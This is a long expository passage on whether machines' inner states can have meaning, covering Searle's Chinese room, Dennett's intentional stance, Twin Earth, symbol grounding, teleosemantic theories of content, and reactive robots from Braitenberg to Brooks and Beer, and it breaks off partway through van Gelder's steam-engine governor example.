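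Critics of Searle's Chinese room argument can say that a second subsystem inside the man understands Chinese. Searle objects that the man's English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one has only rules about which squiggle follows which. He adds that the stomach also processes information at some level of description. If good inputs and outputs are enough to make the Chinese subsystem a mind, he sees no principled way to exclude the stomach.

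Searle's point about memorising relies on a weak inference, because a whole can lack a property that one of its parts has. A leaky house can contain a watertight jar. If the memorised program were a second mind, the man might know as little about it as he knows about the workings of his liver. This objection blocks Searle's refutation, but it doesn't show that anything in the room understands Chinese. The critics' evidence for that is the quality of the answers, and the two sides disagree about whether good answers are enough.

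### What sensors and motors change

Another reply is that a robot could understand, even though Schank's program understands nothing. The robot would have a television camera, and its computer would make it walk about, hammer nails and eat. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* connects this reply with causal theories of reference, which explain what a word stands for through its causal links to things.

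Searle points out that the reply abandons strong AI's original claim, since it adds causal relations with the world to the program. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the characters that reach him now come from the camera, and some of those he passes out drive the motors, but he doesn't know this and follows the same kind of rules as before. He concludes that the robot has no intentional states and moves only because of its wiring and program.

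The sensors and motors do change the argument. The man still runs the program, but the critics now say that understanding requires both the program and its links to the world, and those links belong to the robot. The man's ignorance of the links is not evidence that they are missing or useless. The forecaster's pressure value depends on the air pressure even though nothing in the computer represents the cable to the barometer. Similarly, no single cell in Searle's visual system represents the fact that its signals come from an eye. By Newell and Simon's definition, the robot's symbol for a hamburger designates a hamburger if the symbol enables the robot to pick one up.

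The robot reply doesn't show that the robot understands anything. A thermostat has a sensor and a switch, and few people think it understands warmth. The reply also gives the robot both a camera and limbs, so it doesn't settle whether sensing is enough for meaning or the system must also act. Later theorists of symbol grounding tried to specify which links between symbols and the world matter.

Searle concedes that if a robot's behaviour were indistinguishable from a person's over a wide range, it would be rational, even irresistible, to attribute intentionality to the robot. He would withdraw the attribution on learning that a formal program produced the behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett would not consider that discovery a reason to withdraw it.

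### Dennett's three stances

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguishes three ways to predict what a thing will do. Someone who takes the physical stance uses the thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics, as a cook roughly does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the thing will work as designed. This lets people predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or chips, but the prediction fails if someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. For example, they would predict that a chess computer will not take a knight if it can see that it would later lose a rook as a result.

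Dennett claims that anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in abundance is a believer in the full sense. He excludes a lectern, because the stance gives us no predictions about it that we didn't already have. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there, but we already knew that it would stay where it is. With people, animals and computers, the stance is often the only practical way to predict behaviour.

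The thermostat does qualify as a believer, though barely. When the computer scientist John McCarthy wrote that thermostats can be said to have beliefs, Searle replied that any theory which denies the difference between people and thermostats on this point is false. Dennett instead asks what a thermostat's beliefs could be about. It has no concept of heat or of a boiler, even if we might say that it believes the room is too cold and wants the boiler on. With different attachments, the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its inner state means little more than that something is too low.

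Dennett then gives the thermostat more links to the world. He adds an eye that can recognise huddled, shivering people, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold the room is, and enough geography to infer that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It can also choose its fuel, buy from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. Each addition needs more internal structure and connects the "too low" state to more of the device's other states. The device would now be hard to use on a water tank, because a tank has no shivering occupants for it to recognise. The range of things its states could be about shrinks until only one interpretation fits in practice, though never in principle. Dennett finds "no magic moment" at which the device starts to represent the world.

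On this account, inner states gain meaning by degrees through contact with an environment, which includes acting as well as sensing. Internal organisation matters too, since a camera wired to a simple switch would do little to narrow down what the switch's states could be about. But organisation alone can't determine which of two identical boilers a thermostat's state is about. That depends on which boiler the thermostat is connected to. Dennett says that people's beliefs would likewise be about different objects if they lived on an exact replica of the Earth.

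One can accept the intentional stance and still think that a simple thermostat qualifies as having beliefs too easily. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* adds what it calls a unity condition. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many different signals, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. Saying that the animal wants food therefore unifies behaviour that the chemistry does not. In a simple thermostat, the bending strip explains every switch, so attributing beliefs to it adds no unity. There is a stronger case for attributing beliefs to the enriched thermostat.

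### Whether the patterns are real

Dennett argues that there is something objective about beliefs, even if a believer is whatever we can predict in a certain way. He imagines Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone. They could calculate exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move when he orders 500 shares by telephone. But they might miss the objective fact that countless other movements would have placed the same order, with much the same effect on the market.

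*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) uses data compression to explain what makes such a pattern real. A picture of 900 dots arranged in black and white bars takes 900 bits to send dot by dot, but far fewer to send as "ten black, ten white, repeat". If printing errors have changed some dots, one can send the rule and a list of exceptions. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list of dots, whether or not anyone has found that description.

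The entropy formula from Conant and Ashby's proof shows how much noise reduces the saving. If each dot has probability *p* of being wrong, the most efficient list of exceptions takes about 900 × H(*p*) bits on average. That is about 73 bits when 1 per cent of dots are wrong and 730 when 25 per cent are. At 50 per cent, the list takes the full 900 bits because no pattern remains.

Attributing beliefs and desires to a system compresses the description of its behaviour in a similar way. Dennett's example is the Game of Life, a grid in which each cell switches on or off according to how many of its eight neighbours are on. In principle, one could build a chess-playing computer out of trillions of these cells. An observer who recognises that it is playing chess can usually predict its next move by working out the best one, while an observer who knows only the rule for cells would have to follow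 them all through hundreds of thousands of steps.

On this view, a pattern exists whether or not anyone observes it, but which pattern to use is up to the observer. Dennett describes two people, Brown and Jones, who attribute somewhat different beliefs and desires to a woman, Ella. Both predict her behaviour well and dismiss their wrong predictions as noise, yet they can disagree even about whether she will kill herself. Dennett accepts that there may be no deeper fact about which of them has described her real beliefs.

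*Really Real Patterns (2022)* finds it unclear how far this commits Dennett to realism, and proposes a stricter test. A system is a good instance of a pattern only if a short program can translate the system's states into that pattern. This test could help with Searle's stomach example. With a long enough codebook, someone could match the stages of digestion to a series of Chinese answers, but the codebook would have to contain the answers.

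### Original and derived intentionality

Even a real pattern would not satisfy Searle. A shopping list is about milk because someone wrote it as a reminder to buy milk. Philosophers call this derived intentionality because the list gets it from people, whereas original intentionality doesn't come from anyone else's. Searle holds that brains produce their own intentionality, that people extend theirs to their tools, and that whatever intentionality a computer appears to have is solely in the minds of its programmers and users.

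Dennett thinks that people and thermostats differ in degree, that we interpret both by the same principles, and that the intentional stance works on people because evolution designed them to be rational. If having a designer makes a thermostat's intentionality derived, human intentionality looks derived too. Searle could answer that natural selection has no purposes, so it has no intentionality to pass on. But then a process without a mind has produced states that are about things, and it is hard to see why an engineer's purposes would prevent a machine's states from being about things in their own right. Searle would have to base the difference on the brain's causal powers, not on who or what made the device.

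Suppose everyone leaves a town, but the enriched thermostat keeps ordering fuel from an automated dealer and heating an empty house. Searle would say its states are about nothing, because nobody is left to interpret them. Dennett would say they are still about the house, because they depend on its temperature and control its boiler. The two could agree on how the device is built and everything it does, and still disagree about whether its states need anything more to be about the house.

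## How contact with an environment could give inner states their meaning, 1975 to 2018

Before Dennett imagined his replica of the Earth, the philosopher Hilary Putnam used a better-known imaginary planet in an argument about the meaning of words.

### Twin Earth and the brain in a vat

Putnam (1973) described Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like ours except that a different liquid fills its seas and falls as rain. People there call the liquid "water", and at normal temperatures nobody could distinguish it from ours, but it has a long chemical formula that Putnam abbreviates to XYZ. Suppose that Oscar lives on Earth, that he has a duplicate on Twin Earth, and that neither knows any chemistry. The argument in Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, goes roughly as follows:

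1. Oscar and his duplicate are in the same psychological state, if we count only what is inside them.
2. Oscar's word "water" applies to H₂O and not to XYZ. His duplicate's word applies to XYZ and not to H₂O.
3. What is inside a speaker therefore doesn't determine what the speaker's words apply to.

Philosophers call this conclusion semantic externalism. A human body is mostly water, so nobody on Twin Earth could be an exact duplicate of Oscar, but choosing a substance that bodies don't contain avoids this problem.

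Step 2 is harder to defend. "Jade" applies to two different minerals, and "water" may apply to both liquids. In *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'*, Putnam (1982) wrote that whether he treats the Twin Earth word as having a different meaning depends on why he is translating it. *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that Putnam's verdict needs the philosopher Saul Kripke's stronger claim that water is necessarily H₂O. Putnam later distanced himself from that claim. Dennett's example makes a similar point about particular objects, without any chemistry.

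Oscar and his duplicate have had contact with different substances, but this contact doesn't have to include action. By Putnam's reasoning, someone on Earth who had only watched the rain through a window would also have thoughts about H₂O.

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam used the same idea against a familiar sceptical worry. He imagined that all thinking creatures have always been brains in vats, and that a computer gives them the experiences of ordinary life. When one of them tries to raise a hand, the computer makes it see and feel the hand go up. He argued that nobody can truly think "I am a brain in a vat":

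1. A word refers to vats only if its users have the right kind of causal connection with vats.
2. The brains have never seen or touched a vat. Some feature of the computer's program prompts their use of the word "vat".
3. Their thought "I am a brain in a vat" is therefore not about real vats. At most, it is about the vats in their simulated world, and in that world they have bodies and are not in vats. The thought is false.
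4. If someone is not a brain in a vat, the same thought is false for the ordinary reason.

The brain-in-a-vat argument relies on semantic externalism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Brains in a Vat* explains. It is still far from clear what the argument proves, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument*. It does not rule out the possibility that a surgeon removed someone's brain last night and put it in a vat, because that person learned the word "vat" from real vats.

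The brains in Putnam's story are agents in a digital environment, because their commands affect what the computer makes them sense next. Acting in this environment doesn't enable them to think about trees, because it contains no trees. But it may be enough for their word "tree" to refer to the part of the program that produces their experiences of trees.

### Symbols defined by other symbols

Putnam's argument doesn't explain how a system could get from sensory signals to symbols. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad took up this question in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), asking how a program's symbols could have meanings of their own, and not only the meanings that people read into them. He compared the program to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Unlike the man in Searle's Chinese room, who knew English, this learner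 has no other language to rely on. Each string of characters the learner looks up leads only to more strings, and the learner never finds out what any of them mean.

Harnad proposed connecting symbols to the world through two kinds of nonsymbolic representation. Iconic representations are analogues of the sensory patterns that objects produce. Categorical representations are detectors, some inborn and some learned, that respond to the features shared by members of a category. The system's elementary symbols name these categories, and the system can combine them to form other symbols. For example, if "horse" and "stripes" each have a detector, "zebra" can mean a horse with stripes, and someone who has never seen a zebra could recognise one.

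This lets the learner connect the words in the dictionary to things in the world, and it requires senses but not limbs. However, it doesn't solve the problem of error found in the examples of the match and the thermostat's metal strip. If the horse detector responds to a mule at dusk, the system may have made a mistake, or its symbol may mean "horse, or mule at dusk".

### How a state can be wrong

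According to the simplest causal theory, an inner state represents whatever causes it. Suppose someone sees crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. Since paper caused the state, the theory implies that the state represents cats or crumpled paper, so the person made no mistake. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that philosophers, following Jerry Fodor, call this the disjunction problem, because every apparent error adds another "or" to what the state represents.

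Fred Dretske began with a strict notion of information. A state R indicates a condition C if, under certain background conditions, C always holds when R occurs:

P(C | R) = 1

A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door if only people ring doorbells in that neighbourhood. If squirrels began to ring them too, a ringing bell would no longer indicate a visitor. On this definition of indication, a state can't indicate something false. To explain how a state can be wrong, Dretske proposed in 1986 that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A stuck fuel gauge still has the function of indicating the fuel level, so it can be wrong.

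Most of these theorists take a thing's biological function to be an effect for which natural selection favoured things of that type. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so only pumping is its function. A diseased heart still has this function even when it can't pump. Theories that use such functions to explain what a state is about are called teleosemantic.

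Dretske tested his proposal on the case of ocean bacteria that oxygen kills. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which in their part of the ocean leads down to sediment with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. This counts as an error if we say the magnets have the function of indicating sediment with little oxygen. But we could also say their function is to indicate the local direction of magnetic north, and they did this correctly, because the bar magnet had changed that direction.

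Dretske replied that a creature can represent a distant thing only if it can learn any number of new ways to detect it. A child may learn to recognise a dog by its shape, then by its bark and the sound of its claws on the stairs. Since the child can always learn another signal, the child's state represents the dog and not a list of signals. But the philosopher Barry Loewer pointed out that learning stops at death, so the list is eventually complete. The requirement would also mean that inborn perception has no content. In 1988, Dretske dropped the requirement as a general condition but continued to hold that the kind of content that explains behaviour depends on learning.

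### Signals and their users

In Ruth Millikan's theory, first published in 1984, a representation is a message from a producer to a consumer, which is any system that responds to the message. Natural selection or learning must have shaped the producer and consumer to work together. Such consumers exist because their responses to these messages succeeded on past occasions, and the message represents the condition that had to hold for those responses to succeed.

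A honeybee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances, and other bees watch and fly off. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) supposes that two seconds of vertical waggling correspond to nectar 400 metres away in the direction of the sun. When bees responded to this dance in the past, the flight fed the hive if there was nectar at that place. The dance is therefore about nectar at that place, and it is wrong if someone has removed the flowers. The bees also needed gravity, but the dance is not about gravity, because gravity doesn't vary with the dance.

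The signal doesn't have to be reliable. A beaver slaps its tail on the water to warn others of danger, and they dive. Even if most slaps are false alarms, the dives that saved beavers from predators explain why beavers still respond to the slap, so it means danger. This is an advantage over Dretske's theory, which requires the probability of danger given a slap to be one, at least while the signal is acquiring its function.

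David Papineau developed a related theory that begins with desires. On this theory, a desire's content is the effect for which selection or learning favoured it. A belief's content is the condition that guarantees that actions based on it will satisfy the desires behind them. If someone wants food and goes to the fridge because of a certain belief, the content of that belief is that there is food in the fridge. But actions usually depend on many beliefs. Going to the fridge also requires beliefs about where it is and where one is standing.

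### The frog and the black pellet

When something small and dark moves past a frog, a state in the frog's visual system makes it shoot out its tongue. In a pond, the frog usually catches an insect this way, but it will also snap at a small black pellet moving past. The theories differ on whether the frog makes a mistake when it snaps at the pellet.

On the simplest causal theory, a frog that snaps at a pellet hasn't made a mistake, because pellets are among the causes of its inner state. Dretske's original proposal gives no definite answer. If the frog's detector has the function of indicating insects, it also has the function of indicating small, dark, moving things, because it detects insects by detecting those. His 1986 requirement helps only if the frog can learn new ways to detect insects.

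On Millikan's theory, the consumer is the mechanism that moves the tongue. Frogs have this mechanism because its snaps fed their ancestors, and those snaps succeeded because the target was food. The state therefore represents frog food, and the frog is wrong about the pellet.

Karen Neander argued that a frog that snaps at a pellet represents it correctly. On her theory, a perceptual state represents what the sensory system has the function of responding to. Natural selection can favour only sensitivities that some animals have, and no frog's eye is sensitive to nutrition. The frog's state therefore represents something small, dark and moving, which the pellet is. Neander adds that the state represents this object, and not just the light on the retina, because natural selection favoured the response to the light as a means of responding to the object, not the other way round. Frogs can still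 make mistakes on her account. For example, a frog with a damaged thalamus may snap at an experimenter's hand or its own legs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes these answers and two others. Nicholas Agar includes every property that helped cause the selection, while Manolo Martínez appeals to the natural kind that explains why these properties are found together.

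| Account | What the frog's state represents | Is the frog wrong about the pellet? |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest causal theory | Anything that causes it, including pellets | No |
| Dretske's original proposal | No definite answer | No definite answer |
| Millikan | Frog food | Yes |
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | No |
| Agar | Small, dark, moving frog food | Yes |
| Martínez | Something like a fly | Yes |

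Paul Pietroski objected to Millikan's answer with a story about imaginary creatures called kimu. A mutation makes some of them sense red and enjoy it, so they climb a hill each morning to see the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state that red causes in the kimu represents a place without snorf. But if someone plants a red flag among snorf, the kimu will go to it. Millikan accepted this consequence and replied that what a state represents need not be what causes it. For example, a tortoise can recognise something as food although it can't see nutrition.

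No experiment could settle whether the frog's inner state represents food or an object with a certain look, because everyone agrees about what the frog does and how its eye works. They disagree about what the state's content should explain. Food explains why frogs still have the reflex, while the look of the object explains what triggers it on a given occasion. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports a consensus that no earlier solution was convincing. Dennett sees no problem in leaving the frog's content indeterminate, but human thought needs more precise content, since people can think of something as a fly without thinking of it as food.

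### A man without a history

Donald Davidson's 1987 story of Swampman illustrates a stranger consequence of theories that appeal to selection. Lightning strikes a swamp, and by coincidence the particles form an exact physical duplicate of Davidson. Swampman greets Davidson's friends and talks about philosophy, and nobody notices a difference. But natural selection has never favoured any of his parts, and he has never learned anything, so the standard teleosemantic theories imply that his inner states are about nothing.

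Swampman is an agent in an environment from the start and lacks only a past, so his case separates acting from having a history. Everyone would agree that some of his thoughts are defective, since he can't remember Davidson's wedding, but many people find it incredible that he can't even see a tree as a tree.

Dretske asked readers to distrust this reaction. He imagined a storm in a junkyard assembling a duplicate of his old Toyota Tercel, except that the "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the amount of fuel in the "tank". The gauge isn't failing at anything, because nobody designed it to do anything, though we might want to call it broken. Neander adds that anything so intricately organised in nature comes from design or selection, which makes it hard to judge an imaginary exception. Critics reply that Swampman may be conscious, and if something looks red to him, that state already seems to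 be about something.

Millikan compares meaning with water. Before people knew chemistry, they could imagine water that wasn't H₂O, but they were wrong to think it possible. She argues that we can similarly imagine Swampman having thoughts even if this isn't really possible. Our generalisations about people work because people share an evolutionary history that Swampman lacks. Shea objects that the same predictions would work for Swampman. If we know what Davidson would do on seeing a bus approach, we know what Swampman would do, which suggests that they share some present property that makes the predictions work.

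Other defenders of teleosemantics define functions without appealing to history. Bence Nanay holds that a trait has a function if performing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. On this account, Swampman's eyes have functions from the moment he appears. Critics have attacked this account of functions too.

### Meaning from a state's role inside the system

One could also conclude that meaning doesn't depend on history or surroundings. On inferential-role accounts, a state's content depends on which other states lead to it and which it leads to. The concept of a dog would get its content from links such as those from "it is brown, furry and barks" to "it is a dog", and from "it is a dog" to "it might bite". Swampman has all of these links, so he has the concept.

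The approach works best for logical words. Anyone who infers "it is raining and it is cold" from "it is raining" and "it is cold", and infers each part from the whole, seems to understand "and". For most other concepts, Shea describes a dilemma. If every inference helps determine a concept's content, learning that some dogs can't bark changes the content of one's concept of a dog and of every concept connected to it. If only some inferences do, somebody has to say which, and no one has found a list that most people share and that is detailed enough to distinguish one concept from another.

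Twin Earth creates a further problem, because Oscar and his duplicate make exactly the same inferences with the word "water". Inferential role alone therefore can't explain why their words apply to different liquids. Internalists can reply that it explains narrow content, which a person shares with any exact duplicate. Narrow content may explain why Oscar and his duplicate both reach for a glass when thirsty, but it doesn't determine whether their thoughts are true. In the frog, the state's internal role is to start the tongue moving, whether the target is an insect or a pellet.

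### Success, feedback and exploitable relations

Shea's theory keeps the idea that content explains success but allows a much shorter history. He asks what gives content to the simpler states that cognitive scientists find in brains, leaving aside beliefs, desires and conscious states. He sees two obstacles to Millikan's approach. First, brain areas connect in so many directions that it is hard to identify a single consumer of a signal. Second, people acquire most of their representations through general learning mechanisms, whose evolved functions are too broad to fix particular contents. If someone learns to recognise the call of a loon, a water bird, the evolved function of finding patterns in sound doesn't determine whether the new state represents loons, one individual loon or just the pattern of sound.

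Shea calls his theory varitel semantics. It has three main parts. A task function is an outcome that a system produces robustly and that some process has stabilised:

1. The outcome must be robust, which means that the system produces it in response to different inputs and in different conditions. If a plant closes its flowers only when the temperature changes, the outcome isn't robust. It is minimally robust if a change in light also makes the plant close them.
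2. Something must have stabilised the outcome. Natural selection can do this, and so can learning from feedback or the outcome's own contribution to keeping the organism alive. Deliberate design can take the place of such a history.
3. The system must produce the outcome through inner states that stand in exploitable relations to the environment. A state may correlate with some external condition, or the relations between several states may match relations between things outside, as the distances on a map match distances on the ground.

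Shea mentions Dretske's example of an animal that learns to reach to the right for a peanut when a light comes on. With a few numbers added, the example can illustrate Shea's own theory. Suppose an experimenter hides a peanut under one of two cups, equally often on the left and the right. A signal, either a light or a tone, comes on in 90 per cent of the trials with the peanut on the right and 10 per cent of those with it on the left. Either signal puts a raccoon into an inner state R.

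| Peanut | Trials | Trials with R | Trials without R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Left | 50 | 5 | 45 |

At first, the raccoon reaches at random and finds the peanut about 50 times in 100. Reaching right in state R and left otherwise would succeed 90 times in 100, and the raccoon settles into this habit because it gets more peanuts that way. Getting the peanut is now a task function, because the raccoon gets it with either signal and from different positions, and because past peanuts explain why the habit persists. The exploitable relation is the correlation between R and the peanut's position. R raises the probability that the peanut is on the right from 0.5 to 0.9.

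R correlates even better with "light or tone", since it occurs exactly when one of them does. But that correlation explains the raccoon's success only because the signals correlate with the peanut. On Shea's account, content comes from the correlation that directly explains the success, even if another correlation is stronger, so R represents that the peanut is on the right. In five trials out of 100, R occurs when the peanut is on the left, and this misrepresentation explains why the raccoon finds nothing.

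If a second raccoon formed by chance in a swamp, it would have no task functions at first. Shea argues that it would also have no pattern of success and failure for content to explain. Once it began to find peanuts and change its habits, its states could acquire content within an afternoon. This is a better answer to the Swampman case than one that requires an evolutionary history, although anyone who thinks Swampman can see a tree as soon as he forms will still reject it.

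Some critics think that Shea's conditions admit too many systems. Others doubt that content adds anything to a causal description of how a system works. The abstract of Shea's reply to his reviewers lists Frances Egan's objection that content explains nothing on his account. In the raccoon's case, the wiring from ear to paw explains each movement without mentioning peanuts. But explaining why this wiring survived the training when other habits disappeared requires mentioning where the peanuts were.

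### What each theory requires

These theories divide the claim that meaning depends on an environment into several claims of different strengths.

| Account | Contact with an environment | Action | History of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam, for most words | Yes | No | No |
| Harnad | Yes, through the senses | No | No |
| Inferential role | No | No | No |
| Neander | Yes | Indirectly, since selection works through behaviour | Yes |
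| Dretske in 1988, for content that explains behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes, through learning |
| Millikan | Yes | Yes, by whatever uses the signal | Yes |
| Shea | Yes | Yes | Usually, though design can replace it |
| Nanay | Yes | Yes, since the states guide actions | No |

None of these theories requires a self-model. The raccoon's state R is about a peanut. To learn from the peanuts, the raccoon's brain may need to keep some trace of which way the animal reached, but the theories don't require a representation of the raccoon itself.

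Theories differ on what would give meaning to the pressure value stored by the forecasting program with the barometer. A simple causal theory requires only the link between the value and the air over the town. On Shea's account, the meaning depends on what outcome the value helps to produce, and printing accurate forecasts may count if the designers built the program to do that. On Millikan's account, someone else can do the acting, as when one bee dances and another flies. A harbour master who closes the port in response to the forecast could be the consumer whose actions give the program states about storms, provided that past successes had shaped the program and its user to work together.

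## Intelligent behaviour without inner models, 1984 to 2009

While philosophers were developing these theories of content, some brain scientists and roboticists doubted that intelligent behaviour needs many representations. Their examples were machines that constantly act in an environment but store almost nothing about it.

### Vehicles that seem to love and fear

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described some of the simplest examples in his 1984 book *Vehicles*. One type of vehicle has two light sensors at the front, each wired to a motor that drives one of the two rear wheels. It has no memory and does not compute where the light is.

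Suppose a lamp stands ahead and to the left, so the left sensor reads 6 and the right sensor reads 4. In vehicles 2a and 2b, light speeds the motors up, so let each wheel's speed equal the reading its motor receives. In vehicles 3a and 3b, light slows the motors down, so let the speed be 10 minus that reading. A vehicle turns towards the side of its slower wheel.

| Vehicle | Wires | Left wheel | Right wheel | Behaviour | Braitenberg's description |
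|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | Same side | 6 | 4 | Turns away from the lamp and slows down in the dark | A coward |
| 2b | Crossed | 4 | 6 | Turns towards the lamp and hits it at speed | Aggressive |
| 3a | Same side | 4 | 6 | Turns towards the lamp and stops in front of it | In love |
| 3b | Crossed | 6 | 4 | Slows down near the lamp, then turns away and leaves | An explorer |

Braitenberg's vehicles were thought experiments, although the reviewer Cosma Shalizi points out that people had built very similar machines in the 1940s and 1950s. *Planet Braitenberg* (Smart, 2020) recreates the vehicles in a video-game engine, with simulated cameras for eyes and friction at the wheels.

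Someone who saw only the behaviour of vehicle 2b might suppose that it recognises lamps and wants to destroy them. Braitenberg thought people generally make this mistake because it is easier to build a machine and see what it does than to work out what is inside a machine by watching it. One can still describe the vehicle as having beliefs. Under a theorem by Virgo and colleagues, an observer can attribute beliefs to any good regulator. They compare a doorstop with a detective. The doorstop has only one state, so the belief attributed to it never changes, while the detective's beliefs change with each new clue. They think many simple robots fall between the two.

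### Robots that look again

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, wanted to build useful machines on similar principles. Earlier mobile robots sensed their surroundings, built a model of them, planned a route through the model and only then moved. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks complains that these robots were extremely slow, even in specially prepared rooms where almost nothing moved. During experiments with Shakey, a robot from the late 1960s, someone would secretly move a block, usually only once in a run of many hours. Shakey might notice later, if the change affected its current task. The Cart, a robot at Stanford, lost track of its position because the shadows moved with the sun.

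Brooks set out his alternative in a 1991 essay, "Intelligence without representation". He built a robot's control system in layers, each of which connects sensors to motors and works by itself:

1. The lowest layer keeps the robot from hitting things.
2. The next makes it wander about.
3. A third makes it look for distant places and head towards them.

A higher layer can override signals in a lower one, but the lower one keeps running. If the third layer breaks down, the robot still wanders without hitting the furniture. It has no central map to update when someone leaves a chair in the corridor; the lowest layer responds to the chair itself. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model, provided the robot senses it often enough.

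Herbert, a robot that Jonathan Connell built in Brooks's laboratory, collected empty drink cans from people's desks. Its arm began to reach when its wheels stopped in front of a can, so the arm needed no separate signal that a can was there. Its hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so it would also close on a can that someone held out to it. But Herbert could not fetch a can from a particular office on request or plan an efficient route around the building. Another robot from the laboratory, Maja Matarić's Toto, stored a map of landmarks so that it could return to one it had passed earlier.

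Brooks objected to a central model made of symbols for objects, which the rest of the system must consult before acting. He was therefore not against every kind of stored information, and *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes his complaint that critics took him to advocate "absolutely no representation".

In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, Kirsh (1991) says that Brooks's robots are full of wires whose signals vary with edges and other things in the world. If that counts as representation, Brooks accepts representations too. Kirsh thinks the real dispute is about concepts. Someone with the concept of red can think of both an apple and paint as red, and can consider whether something out of sight might be red. According to Kirsh, Brooks and his colleagues challenge other researchers to show that more than about 3 per cent of human activity requires concepts.

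Kirsh agrees that a surprising amount of intelligent behaviour doesn't require inner models. A person doing a jigsaw puzzle can look for a distinctive corner, try a piece and see whether it fits. No correct move ruins a later one, so the player doesn't have to plan ahead. Similarly, a robot could recognise doors by two opposite corners, as long as it stays upright and the doors all have the same shape.

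Making tea for guests is harder. The host has to know how many people are coming, get out enough cups and biscuits, and arrange them on the tray so that nothing falls off on the way to the parlour. A system like Herbert's could take over the pouring and stirring, but the number of guests in the next room is not visible in the teapot. Kirsh lists five kinds of activity that cause this problem:

- dealing with other agents whose behaviour one has to predict;
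- preparing for things beyond the reach of the senses, such as future dangers;
- taking an objective view of a situation, for instance to follow a new recipe or use advice;
- solving problems, such as how much paper it takes to wrap a parcel;
- creative activities that no present stimulus controls, including much of language.

He also imagines hearing that a friend has broken both legs. He now expects to see someone on crutches, so he can recognise his friend from far away. The news has changed how he will interpret something he hasn't yet seen.

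The jigsaw and the tea tray suggest that a system can do without a model when its sensors can pick up the information it needs at the moment it has to act. Whether a system needs a model depends on the task, so success with cans is weak evidence that a system could handle the tea tray without one. It also depends on how many tasks the system must handle, which is why the later proofs that agents have world models apply only to broadly competent agents.

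Brooks also thought that researchers should build physical robots. Oren Etzioni replied in *Intelligence without Robots* that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient for studying complete agents in real environments. He proposed programs that work inside operating systems and databases, which are cheaper to experiment with. A program that searches real folders and moves real files has to cope with changes that other users make, just as Herbert does when people move cans. Etzioni's reply doesn't challenge much of Brooks's case for acting in a real environment, but it removes one reason for requiring a body.

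### An agent that catches circles

Brooks designed his robots by hand. In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003), Randall Beer studied a simulated agent whose nervous system came from a genetic algorithm. Genetic algorithms start with random candidates and, over many generations, keep those that score best and make slightly altered copies of them. Circles and diamonds fell towards the agent one at a time, and it could move only left or right. It scored well if it ended up beneath the circles and far from the diamonds.

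The agent sensed objects through seven rays, which reported how near an object was in seven directions. Its network had seven sensory neurons, five neurons in the middle that were all connected to one another, and two motor neurons. Each neuron followed an equation of this form:

τ ds/dt = −s + Σ wⱼ σ(sⱼ + θⱼ) + I

Here *s* is the neuron's state, τ sets how slowly it changes, and *I* is any input from a ray. The sum adds the outputs of the other neurons, each weighted by its connection strength *w*. The function σ turns a neuron's state into an output between 0 and 1, and θ shifts the point at which the output rises. Because the state changes gradually, it carries traces of earlier inputs, which gives this agent a little memory that a Braitenberg vehicle lacks.

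The best evolved agent moved beneath a falling object and then swung from side to side, scanning it. It gradually settled beneath a circle but moved away from a diamond. Beer treated the network, the body and the falling object as a single dynamical system, meaning a set of quantities whose present values determine how they change. When he swapped one shape for the other early in the fall, the agent treated the object as the new shape, and when he swapped them late, it treated the object as the old one. Swaps in between gave varying results, which suggests that the agent's choice emerged over time from its movements and what they caused it to sense, rather than at a single moment.

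In his commentary *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, Andy Clark calls Beer's analysis a tour de force. He notes that telling circles from diamonds looks suited to the traditional approach, which would divide the task into steps such as detecting features and choosing a category. Beer explained the behaviour without assigning those steps to parts of the network.

Tasks like this may not require even that small amount of memory. *Reactive agents and perceptual ambiguity* compares agents with and without internal memory on a task where identical sensory states sometimes require different responses. Both kinds succeeded. An agent without memory can't distinguish two objects that look the same at a given moment, but it can move to where they look different. This shows how acting can replace memory, at least while the object is still there to look at.

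### The steam-engine governor

The philosopher Tim van Gelder drew a more general conclusion from a machine of the eighteenth century. A steam engine has to run at a steady speed although its load and the pressure in its boiler keep changing. In a 1995 paper, van Gelder compared two ways to achieve this. A computational governor would follow a list of instructions:

1. Measure the engine's speed.
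2. Compare it with the desired speed. If they match, return to step 1.
3. Measure the steam pressure and calculate how far to move the throttle valve.
4. Move the valve and return to step 1.

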